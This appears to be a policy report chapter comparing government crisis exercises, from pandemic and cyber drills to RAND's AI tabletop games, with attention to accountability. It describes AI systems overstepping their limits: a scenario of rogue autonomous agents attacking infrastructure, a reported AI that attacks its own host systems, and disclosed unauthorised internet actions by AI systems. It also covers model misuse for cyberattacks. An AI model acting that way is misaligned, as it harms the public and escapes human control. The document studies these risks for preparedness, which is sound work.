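Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first test of the new approach. It followed a smaller tabletop exercise, Solaris. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reported that feedback from 17 local resilience forums described inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Pegasus simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. On 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, players dealt with its emergence, its containment and the mitigation of its effects.

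This design corrected several faults in Cygnus. It used a new disease instead of influenza, and it started at the beginning of the outbreak. The health department told The MJ that all of England's local resilience forums were taking part. In January 2026 the government's spokesperson in the House of Lords, Baroness Anderson, said that 6,000 professionals had taken part in each phase (Hansard, 2026). The organisers had also involved 2,000 members of the public and held 16 focus groups, some of them with charities and businesses.

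Peers raised two doubts in the same exchange. Baroness Finn pointed out that the exercise took place on separate days with long breaks between them, while a real pandemic wears people down without a pause. Lord Scriven said that local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to retain the staff who had trained during Pegasus. Anderson replied that the health budget included £460 million of long-term investment and that she hoped further funding questions would follow the testing of a new protocol for the forums. If the trained staff leave, the forums will lose institutional memory, a problem the Inquiry described.

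Some of the work arising from Cygnus has now been finished. In March 2026, more than nine years after the exercise, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 influenza strategy and drew on early findings from Pegasus. The same month, the UK government (2026) reported that it had drafted a concept of operations for each catastrophic risk, which covers the first headline recommendation of 2016.

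The full results of Pegasus have taken longer. Asked in Parliament about the three-month deadline and an action plan, Dalton (2025), in *Infectious Diseases*, answered for the health department that a report would come "in due course", but did not commit to an action plan. The report was to wait for a fourth phase, on recovery, which was planned for June 2026 according to the Scottish Government's *Results from pandemic exercise Pegasus*. The March strategy included a promise to publish the full report in winter 2026, but the government does not appear to have done so by early December. Three months from the last day of live play in 2025 would have been the end of January 2026, and even counting from a recovery phase in June would move the deadline only to September.

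Outsiders have more information than they had after Cygnus. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the Inquiry's recommendations, which the department updated in November 2026. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over Public Health England's health protection work, also reports yearly to its advisory board on progress on lessons from incidents and exercises (UKHSA, 2025). But the dashboard covers the Inquiry's recommendations, not the lessons of Pegasus, so Parliament and local councils still need the full Pegasus report and a list of who will carry out each lesson.

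## Cyber exercises, from Eligible Receiver to the US exercises on AI incidents

Eligible Receiver 97 had a very different aftermath from Exercise Cygnus. In June 1997 the US military rehearsed an attack on its computer networks and found that nobody was in charge of defending them as a whole. Eighteen months later a general had that job and the authority to give orders. Civilian agencies later ran their own cyber exercises, and in 2024 one agency adapted the format to attacks on AI systems.

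### Nobody in charge

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, directs the Eligible Receiver series to test how the armed forces plan for a sudden crisis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides from 1999, describes the 1997 exercise, held from 9 to 13 June, as the first large-scale test of the response to an attack on US information systems. Five military commands, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Transportation took part. It was a functional exercise with an element of a wargame, because the defenders faced a live opponent.

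That opponent was a "red team" from the National Security Agency (NSA), which played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies towards them. John Campbell, the general who later handled the follow-up, described the team's instructions at an event transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). With the Pentagon's permission, the team spent about six months looking for ways into military networks. It was told to break in wherever it could, do no damage, and leave a small file as proof. It was not allowed to use inside knowledge, and it relied on hacking tools that anyone could get.

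The attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines were simulations, but the intrusions into military systems were real. This made the results hard to dismiss as far-fetched, since a commander cannot easily dispute an intruder's file on his own computer. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), which draws on declassified records, reports that the exercise also had a physical part, in which players staged the hijacking of a ship at sea. One of the red team's leaders said afterwards that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

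The main organisational finding in the Joint Chiefs' slides was that the Defense Department had no structure or process for coordinating its own defence, and no way to work with the rest of the government, allies or companies during an attack. No one was responsible for that coordination. Campbell recalled a meeting of about 30 people at which John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, asked who was in charge. Campbell could not remember whether he had raised his hand or somebody had poked him, and another general who was there thought someone had kicked Campbell's chair.

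A second finding concerned jurisdiction. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps wrote in an *Observation Report* on the exercise that it was hard to tell one or more criminal acts from a concerted attack on the country. That distinction determines whether law enforcement or the Defense Department has jurisdiction. But in the first hours of an intrusion, nobody may know who is behind it, so the FBI and the military can each have a plausible claim to lead, or each leave it to the other. The Joint Chiefs' slides describe attribution, meaning establishing who or what caused an event, as "very difficult".

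### How the finding became a command

The technical follow-up was quick. According to *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted Department of Defense briefing, specialists were due at the first of the affected commands on 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. The defence secretary was to be briefed on 3 July, and the Joint Staff planned to test the fixes in later exercises.

Nobody had closed the organisational gap by February 1998, when real intruders began breaking into military computers in an incident the Pentagon called Solar Sunrise. The intruders obtained many passwords, and officials worried that the attacks were connected to military operations then planned in the Gulf. They could not trace the source, because the attacks came through a chain of other computers and legal restrictions hindered the search. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California.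 The Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, including the unresolved legal issues and the organisational weaknesses.

Jason Healey, then an Air Force captain, wrote in October 1998 that the chiefs had decided that August to create a task force that would be "in charge" during attacks (*Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)*). The defence secretary approved the task force on 4 December. It began work on 30 December under Campbell's command, according to the official announcement, *Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense Now Operational* (1998).

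The US Air Force's *JTF Computer Network Defense* says the task force's duties included directing action to stop or contain an attack. HHS lacked this kind of authority in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

Assigning that authority was difficult. According to Healey's paper, regional commanders saw outside control of their network defences as meddling. The Navy objected because Air Force officers were to hold both of the top posts. It also resisted giving the task force automatic authority over a unit's systems at a certain alert level, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019). The exercise had found that legal questions and the boundary with the police were among the main difficulties, but the October plans gave the task force no full-time lawyer and no law enforcement staff of its own. It was to borrow that expertise from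 its host agency.

The exercise seems to have turned a general worry into a specific finding and put a named officer to work on it. The real attack, Solar Sunrise, then made further delay hard to defend. Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly" to what became US Cyber Command, the military organisation that absorbed the task force's successors in 2010, but that is a little too strong. Healey's paper, written at the time, gives Solar Sunrise equal weight and adds that the Pentagon had "long recognized" the need for someone to be in charge.

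Campbell thought the plan would probably have failed without the backing of Hamre and Admiral Blair, director of the Joint Staff. It also mattered that the whole problem lay inside one department, because the defence secretary could order the services to accept a new commander. No single official could have given such an order to the hospitals, councils and care homes in Cygnus.

Byron complained that the exercise's designers had given no role to J-5, the staff responsible for policy. When J-5 officers tried to explain what a strategic attack by another country would mean for policy, others dismissed the point as irrelevant to the exercise. Players therefore practised finding and repelling intruders but had little chance to practise deciding how the government should respond.

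### Cyber Storm and the same findings again

The new task force protected only military networks. Companies owned much of the infrastructure that the red team had attacked on paper, and the military could not give them orders. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) became the focal point for civilian cyber security in 2003, and Congress required it to hold exercises.

The first, Cyber Storm, took place from 6 to 10 February 2006. More than 100 public and private organisations in five countries responded to simulated attacks on energy, transport, information technology and telecommunications. They played mainly on a separate network, so nobody broke into real systems.

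DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) contains eight findings, several about roles and information. Responses went well where procedures were clear and players understood them. Where organisations had no existing relationship, players struggled to work out which organisation to contact and whom to ask for there. They also tended to treat each incident separately and had trouble seeing that the incidents formed one campaign. For example, an energy company and an airline might each hold part of the evidence but have no reason to contact each other.

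A group of senior officials was supposed to coordinate the federal response, but it lacked the technical experts to make sense of the reports coming in. It borrowed them from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, which was also the clearing house for information about the attacks. US-CERT did the extra work well, but this reduced its capacity for its own job at the busiest moment. This failure is easy to miss on an organisation chart, which would show an owner for each duty but not that the same people were carrying out both.

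DHS drew up 66 activities in response. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) confirmed that DHS had completed 42 of them by June 2008. Another 16 were under way without completion dates, seven were planned, and there was too little evidence to determine the status of the last one. That is a better record than Britain's after Cygnus, though the two are only loosely comparable because many of the DHS activities were meetings or revisions to procedures, which are easier to finish than an expansion of social care.

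By then DHS had also held Cyber Storm II, in March 2008. Participants reported progress, and many said the exercise had led them to update their contact lists. But GAO found many of the difficulties resembled those of 2006. Some participants still wanted clarity on what law enforcement should do during a cyber incident, which was similar to Byron's question 11 years earlier. Others said the rules on classified material kept useful information from the people who needed it. GAO attended the exercise and interviewed officials from three federal agencies and three industries, and one representative of the states, so its account is independent of DHS but relies on a small number of interviews.

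The next exercise, in September 2010, was the main test of a new National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Players examined the roles, responsibilities and authorities in the plan to help refine it, according to *Cyber Storm*, a history of the series by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now runs the exercises. The series had now produced a written division of labour that people had tried out, which Britain lacked until 2026.

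Responsibility was still a theme in April 2024, when more than 2,200 participants in Cyber Storm IX responded to a simulated attack on data in the cloud. The first finding in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) concerns "shared responsibilities" for cloud security. Cloud companies typically protect the underlying service and leave each customer to protect its own settings and data. An attack through a badly chosen setting falls on the boundary between the company's responsibilities and the customer's.

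The exercises only partly support the conclusion that nobody learned anything in 18 years. GAO compared the 2006 and 2008 exercises directly and found the same difficulties in both. The 2024 finding is different. Players in 2006 did not know whom to call, while the later exercise dealt with a division of duties between a supplier and its customer that hardly existed when the series began. The designers also made roles and information sharing explicit objectives, so some finding under those headings was always likely. The organiser's position has not changed. DHS can write plans and invite companies to exercises, but it has never had the kind of authority over them that Campbell's task force had over military networks.

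### Two exercises on AI incidents

CISA applied this cooperative approach to AI. In June 2024 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, held a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

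The exercise defined an incident as an event that threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that it enabled or created, or of information stored on any of them. The event also had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard categories of computer security. For an AI scribe, a leak of patients' recordings would threaten confidentiality, a hidden change to the drug names it writes would threaten integrity, and an attack that shut it down would threaten availability.

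CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the first exercise was meant to find out how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, what information they and the government could usefully share, and where their plans needed improvement. CISA used the lessons to draft a playbook. A second tabletop exercise later in 2024 tested the draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations.

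CISA tested the document as a draft, which is a strength of this design. The people who would have to use it had a chance to find ambiguities, like those in Crimson Contagion, while CISA could still change the text.

CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies that develop or provide AI, and organisations that adopt it, can report an incident or a weakness to CISA, and what CISA may then do with the information. The playbook's central feature is that this sharing is "voluntary", as the subtitle of CISA's announcement describes it. A hospital that finds someone has tampered with its AI scribe can follow the playbook to report it to CISA. Neither the hospital nor the vendor has a duty under the playbook to do so, although keeping quiet may break another law.

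This keeps CISA well informed but does not make it a forum in Bovens's sense. The arrangement has advantages, since companies may tell a partner things they would hide from a regulator, and during an attack a fast warning to other users may do more good than a penalty a year later. But companies have the least incentive to share when they are at fault, because their reports could become evidence in a lawsuit. A cooperative tabletop is a poor test of whether they would share in that situation, because the companies that take part are probably those most willing to share.

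The playbook's status has since become less clear. By March 2025, CISA had archived the announcement with a notice that its contents might not reflect current policy. The notice does not show that CISA withdrew the playbook, and CISA's page on the exercises still offers the scenarios for others to use.

People who work on AI security evidently still saw a need for incident sharing and response playbooks. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts helped identify and rank the field's greatest needs for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and ranked playbooks for responding to AI incidents third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that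 several of the recommendations could bring those companies business. Their examples do not include incident sharing or playbooks.

### Harm without an intruder

Both AI exercises were about security incidents, so they don't cover most of what happened in the Ontario case. The scribes that recorded the wrong drug were working as their makers had built them, and nobody had attacked them or disrupted their behaviour. Someone could argue that a false entry in a medical record damages the integrity of stored information, but an exercise built around a cyberattack gives players no reason to debate that.

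An advanced AI system might also attack the infrastructure it runs on, a danger that Gekker and colleagues include among their priorities. This case falls between an outside attack and an ordinary mistake. The 2024 definition could cover it, since the definition is based on what is in jeopardy and does not mention an intruder. But it would change who must answer for the damage. After a break-in, the developer and the deployer can both present themselves as victims and blame a criminal. If the system itself caused the damage, the obvious things to examine are how the developer trained it and why the deployer gave it access.

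Even in an attack, information sharing is only the first step. Suppose a criminal alters the scribe's drug names and the vendor reports it to CISA within the hour. Other clinics can then switch the product off, but somebody still has to find the patients who took the wrong medicine, decide whether the vendor's security was negligent, and pay for the injuries. CISA's published objectives for the two exercises do not include compensation or fault. That is reasonable for a security agency running a four-hour exercise, but a company could do well in it and still not know who would pay.

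*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey, published in November 2026 by a programme of the World Internet Conference, also lists emergency response, reviews after an incident, and cross-border exchanges of information and exercises among the most evident gaps. Because it relies on public information and leaves out military uses of AI, it could miss secret exercises such as Eligible Receiver 97, much of whose record was still classified more than 20 years later.

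## RAND's Day After exercises: unknown attackers and a state-backed model

In CISA's 2024 exercises, companies and officials practised sharing information about a cyberattack. The RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, has run exercises on two situations in which willingness to share information would not be enough. In one, a deadly attack is under way and nobody knows who launched it. In the other, criminals are misusing an AI model built by a developer that the players' own government has funded.

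### Two hours and two turns

RAND's "Day After" exercises are two-hour tabletop exercises about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that, on one common definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind them. AGI's effects may be so large and are so uncertain that governments will probably make much of their policy in response to particular crises, but officials can still work out beforehand what they would need in one.

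A US run usually has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In many runs they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world where politics and technology have otherwise hardly changed.

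In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss their aims and options and recommend a course of action to the president. The second turn begins with another briefing, in which the crisis has usually got worse. At the end of the turn, the players judge their earlier decisions. Some groups also ask what could have prevented the crisis.

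A notetaker records the issues that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked, and the plans they wished existed, including needs they only implied. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write the after-action report, so some of its findings are the analysts' interpretations rather than things a player said outright. RAND also calls the exercises games, but they are not wargames, because no teams compete.

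The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many different groups. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025 and more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the total in the hundreds. The newest report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 runs held between April 2025 and May 2026.

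A drawback of the format is that players have only two hours and no preparation, so they mostly rely on what they remember about their government's plans and powers. If they say that the United States has no plan for shutting down infected robots, somebody still has to check whether one exists. In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, evaluators could compare what players did with what the plans told them to do.

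### Twenty-six deaths and no suspect

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a large cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence report describes similar attacks around the world. The players do not learn who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. No one controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

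The figures Smith and colleagues give for the four groups add up to 50 players. Seventeen were current or former officials (seven senior officials and ten government staff), and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials made up the whole fourth group, and the other six were spread across three groups with 39 players in total. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

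The "officials" in Robot Insurgency were therefore mostly analysts playing officials. Analysts can spot a missing legal power as well as anyone, and perhaps better if they have studied the subject, but they are less likely to know which office would actually respond. The most credible findings are those that came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of officials. They include the argument over who was to blame, doubts about whether the government could shut down the machines at risk, and the wish for a private channel to China.

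The scenario cannot show that such an attack is likely. RAND's team emphasised loss of control because people often describe it as a very large risk, while acknowledging that how it might happen is unclear. The communications scholar Sean Lawson criticises a habit of treating such stories as evidence of the threat. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) describes thirty years of American debate about cyber security as following a script in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public will panic. Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs worried about panic, but no members of the public took part, so their worry shows only what the players expected of the public.

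### China, terrorists or a rogue AI

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war that required a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

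The president could not easily do all of these. A government moving forces towards Taiwan would find it very hard to persuade Beijing to coordinate emergency controls on its networks. Players who blamed China in the first turn would have antagonised it for a week before needing its help in the second.

Players also found it hard to wait for better evidence because, in every run, they feared further attacks. That uncertainty inclined them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. Their best response was to look for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

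Players in Eligible Receiver faced a milder version of the same problem in 1997, when they could not tell a crime from an attack by another country. In Robot Insurgency, it was also possible that no person had intended the attack. Its players asked for ways to establish the "origin or owner" of the agents quickly, and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

### What only companies could supply

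Much of the expertise and information the players wanted was in private hands. To understand the agents, the government would need people who could analyse an advanced AI model within hours or days, and many players pointed out that most such people work for AI companies. The government would also need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks to see what the agents were doing. Players disagreed about whether it should build its own team of analysts or arrange in advance to borrow expertise from AI developers.

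The shutdown depended even more on companies. Every group wanted to switch off the machines that were infected or most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would first have to know what machines were in use across the country. The players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. The government would then need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made, sold and operated the machines. Some players proposed building physical off switches into such products, since an infected robot might ignore a command sent over a network. Two groups discussed the drawbacks, including threats to security and civil rights.

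Smith and colleagues present these as missing capabilities, but the shortfalls also imply an accountability gap. The president's advisers would have a duty to stop machines that only the companies could disable. Unless a law or contract had settled the matter beforehand, a robot manufacturer could refuse to disable its products, or agree and then take three days to do it. HHS faced the same kind of gap in Crimson Contagion, where other departments, rather than companies, had the means to act.

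A company whose security failure let the agents in would also have a reason to delay, because it would fear lawsuits. The same fear weakens voluntary reporting to CISA. RAND's report does not mention players raising this conflict, and none of them played such a company.

### Attribution and the people behind an agent

Accountability depends on attribution, because a court or parliament must know whom to summon. The second turn of Robot Insurgency confirms that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. That is enough to call off a confrontation with China, but it leaves the families in Los Angeles with nobody to hold to account, because an AI agent has no money, holds no office and cannot be punished in any ordinary sense.

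Someone trained the model the agents ran on, and someone gave the agents access to tools and networks. A court would want to know whether the developer had seen signs of danger, whether a deployer had switched off a safeguard, or whether a thief had stolen the model and released it, because each answer points to a different defendant. The players asked a similar question about where the agents came from or who owned them, but they wanted the answer in order to choose a response and rally other countries against whoever was responsible. The link to deciding who should answer for the deaths is an inference from the scenario.

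The two purposes also require different evidence. A president may have to act within hours on a judgement that is only probably right, while a court can take years but needs proof against a named party. The emergency response may destroy that proof. In the second turn, players considered counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, and they wanted to restore critical infrastructure from backups. Both the counterattacks and the restoration could erase the records of how the agents got in. Players also wanted to capture copies of the agents for study, and those copies could serve as evidence if somebody kept them properly. A future run could usefully include a prosecutor's request to preserve the data centre that the military wants to destroy.

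Real incidents suggest that attribution can depend heavily on the organisation that ran the system. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and other organisations disclosed that their own AI systems had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and companies together on global problems, argued in a July white paper that the most important gap in governing AI-assisted cyberattacks is a lack of evidence about actual misuse. Each group involved sees only part of the chain of events. A developer may see suspicious requests to its model without knowing whether an attack followed, while a victim sees the damage but not the model involved.

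The players looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, and compensating victims could be one of them. For example, a public fund could pay the families in Los Angeles immediately and recover the money later from anyone found responsible. The families would then have a remedy, but no one would yet have had to explain the deaths.

### FlowGPT and the government that paid for it

The players in RAND's European exercises knew whose model was causing the trouble. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs, one each with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each run had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet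 members, so at least 45 took part, compared with 17 in Robot Insurgency.

FlowGPT is a fictional AI model, among the most capable in the world, and the government has publicly backed and funded its developer. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. The new model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers.

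The players had trouble deciding whether they were in a national crisis. They had no agreed measure of how fast or how widely AI-enabled attacks had to spread before they stopped being a routine problem for the police and cyber security agencies, and debating this took time they could have spent responding. National agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so players could not tell which systems to protect first.

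A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Two of its seven authors, Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, also worked on the FlowGPT report, so RAND was probably looking for this weakness. But the exercises had senior officials work through the consequences, which they could not do by reading the earlier study.

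A threshold also helps hold ministers to account afterwards. If a government has agreed in writing that attacks on a certain number of hospitals in one day count as a national crisis, a parliamentary committee can ask why the cabinet met two days late. Without such a rule, ministers can say they were still assessing the situation, and nobody can easily show they were wrong.

### Funder, customer and regulator

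The government's support for FlowGPT made it harder to act against the model. Players recognised that acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset, with political and economic consequences. For example, a minister who had publicly announced the investment might have to admit that the model was helping criminals extort money from hospitals.

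They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves. They had to rely on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might be biased, and the developer decided what other information to share. The developer had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government that had paid for the model had a reason to accept a reassuring answer.

The players wanted an independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, and they saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to get more information. A funding agreement could, for example, let the state inspect incident logs or bring in outside testers. The state can most easily impose such conditions before it pays. But buying the model also makes it harder to suspend, because a government that uses FlowGPT in its tax offices would interrupt its own work.

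The state would then have three interests in the same model. As funder it wants the company to succeed, as customer it wants the service to continue, and as regulator it may need to restrict or withdraw the product. The scenario included the conflict over funding, and the players discussed it. The rest of this paragraph is inference. If the ministers who chose the developer and bought its product also judge its conduct, they are judging their own decisions. They might be lenient with the company to protect themselves, or blame it for a risk they had accepted. An auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee would be better placed to judge, if it could also get evidence from sources other than the developer and the ministry.

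Europe may find such evidence hard to obtain. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, from the US think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that Europe has the legal authority to oversee advanced models but no equivalent of the UK's institute, which has secure testing processes and close ties with the United States. This matches what the FlowGPT players said they lacked. However, the UK institute helped develop that exercise and had an interest in its players concluding that governments need the kind of service it provides.

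The pressure to create a real FlowGPT is also growing. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) recommend that the EU reduce its strategic dependence on advanced US models. One way it could do this is by funding a European developer. A state that funded one would depend less on a foreign company but more on the success of a domestic one, which would give it the same conflict of interest that troubled the players.

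*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers an earlier point in such a relationship. It reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players had to judge whether the claim was true, and they wanted the government to have the expertise to do so. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation for AI companies, and some options would have given the companies access to classified data. This stage would be the time to settle who could inspect the model and who could order it switched off, because the company would still need something from the state.

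### How a rival model removed the leverage

Before the rival appeared, the government had to deal with only one company. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, close criminals' accounts, add restrictions, or switch the model off. The government could press the developer to do these things, even if doing so was embarrassing, by threatening its funding, contracts or licence to operate.

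None of this works on a model that people have already downloaded. The original developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. If the government restricts FlowGPT, the criminals can move to the rival, while law-abiding businesses lose a useful service and the state loses part of its investment. FlowGPT's developer can also argue against any restriction on the grounds that the attacks would continue without its model.

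A similar sequence began in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, over fears about its use in cyberattacks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them could produce the attack demonstration that had led to the restriction. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, and US export controls could not restrict them. According to the magazine Palladium, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with similar benchmark scores, about a week after Fable 5 became publicly available again. Like the FlowGPT scenario, the episode involved reliance on the developer's own tests and the arrival of a rival.

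Evaluators from the US and UK governments also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators gave the model initial access, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

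The scenario is harsher than the evidence suggests in one respect, because FlowGPT's rival is its equal from the start. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities comparable to those of a closed model released five months earlier. Across the leading open models, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability. A delay of several months, which the FlowGPT players did not have, would give a government time to restrict the closed model and repair hospitals' and power companies' systems.

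A developer could still be held to account after others have lost leverage over its model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but the company decided to publish it on a known date, and a court or regulator with jurisdiction could examine that decision and what testing, if any, came before it. This would do little to stop the attacks, which was the players' aim, but it could matter a great deal to the next developer deciding whether to publish.

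### The missing claimants

In Robot Insurgency, 26 people die, but the after-action report does not discuss compensation for their families or which company might be legally at fault. It says only that players wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. The issues and priorities that Shamir and colleagues list for FlowGPT also omit compensation and legal fault, although criminals had used a state-funded product to attack people who presumably lost money or services. The economic scenarios in *Infinite Potential* do deal with another kind of remedy, safety nets, which pay people because they need help, without anyone having to establish who harmed them. Sytsma reports that players in nearly every run feared that AGI could put whole categories of people out of work and overwhelm existing safety nets.

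The choice of roles explains much of this omission. A national security committee meeting in the first week of a crisis has more urgent business than a lawsuit, and none of the players represented a victim, an insurer or a company's lawyers. RAND could cover these questions by adding a third turn set a year later. In FlowGPT, a hospital that had paid a ransom might sue the developer, which could argue that ministers knew about the risk and kept funding the model. The hospital would then need government documents, but the officials deciding whether to release them would work for one of the parties it might blame.

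The exercises also left nobody responsible for acting on their findings. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, but address them to "the U.S. government or other actors" without naming an agency or setting a deadline. RAND has no authority to do either. The European list of priorities includes escalation thresholds, reviews of cyber defences and channels for obtaining information from developers, but it has no named owner either. However, the officials who played FlowGPT work for the governments that would have to make these changes.

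RAND can, however, test a proposed remedy cheaply before anyone builds it. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency with a fast way for players to attribute the attack, or with better-protected infrastructure, and giving later groups a draft plan to criticise. If players quickly learn the source of the attack but still cannot get a manufacturer to disable its robots, the government would need a legal power or an agreement with the manufacturer as well as better attribution.

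## Intelligence Rising and the private rehearsals of AI companies

RAND's players acted as members of a government, and nobody played the companies that built the models and robots. Intelligence Rising, a wargame that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017, has teams that play AI companies. Real AI companies also hold rehearsals, but they keep the findings private.

### Two states and two companies

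The first version was a free-form role-play. In 2019 its designers turned it into a structured game at a five-day workshop in Oxford, and they later built an online version. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with four teams. Two play states, such as the United States and China, and two play multinational technology companies, such as Google and Tencent. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create the game, players act as elected officials and their AI advisers, or as chief executives and their senior staff.

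Each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research effort across a "technology tree", which shows the basic research that each application depends on. It also picks two "policy actions", which can be almost anything the players think of. All four teams make their choices before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results together, using numerical scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. If a government orders a company to admit safety inspectors in the same turn that the company moves its laboratory abroad, the facilitator has to decide which action succeeds.

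The designers class the game as a tabletop exercise, but it has competing teams and an umpire, so it is a wargame in the sense used here. They made it mainly for teaching. Its two stated purposes are to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI and to explore how AI might plausibly develop.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the three senior facilitators about the lessons for policymakers, the recurring storylines, and how their own views had changed. The findings are therefore the conclusions of three people who ran the game and had helped to design it.

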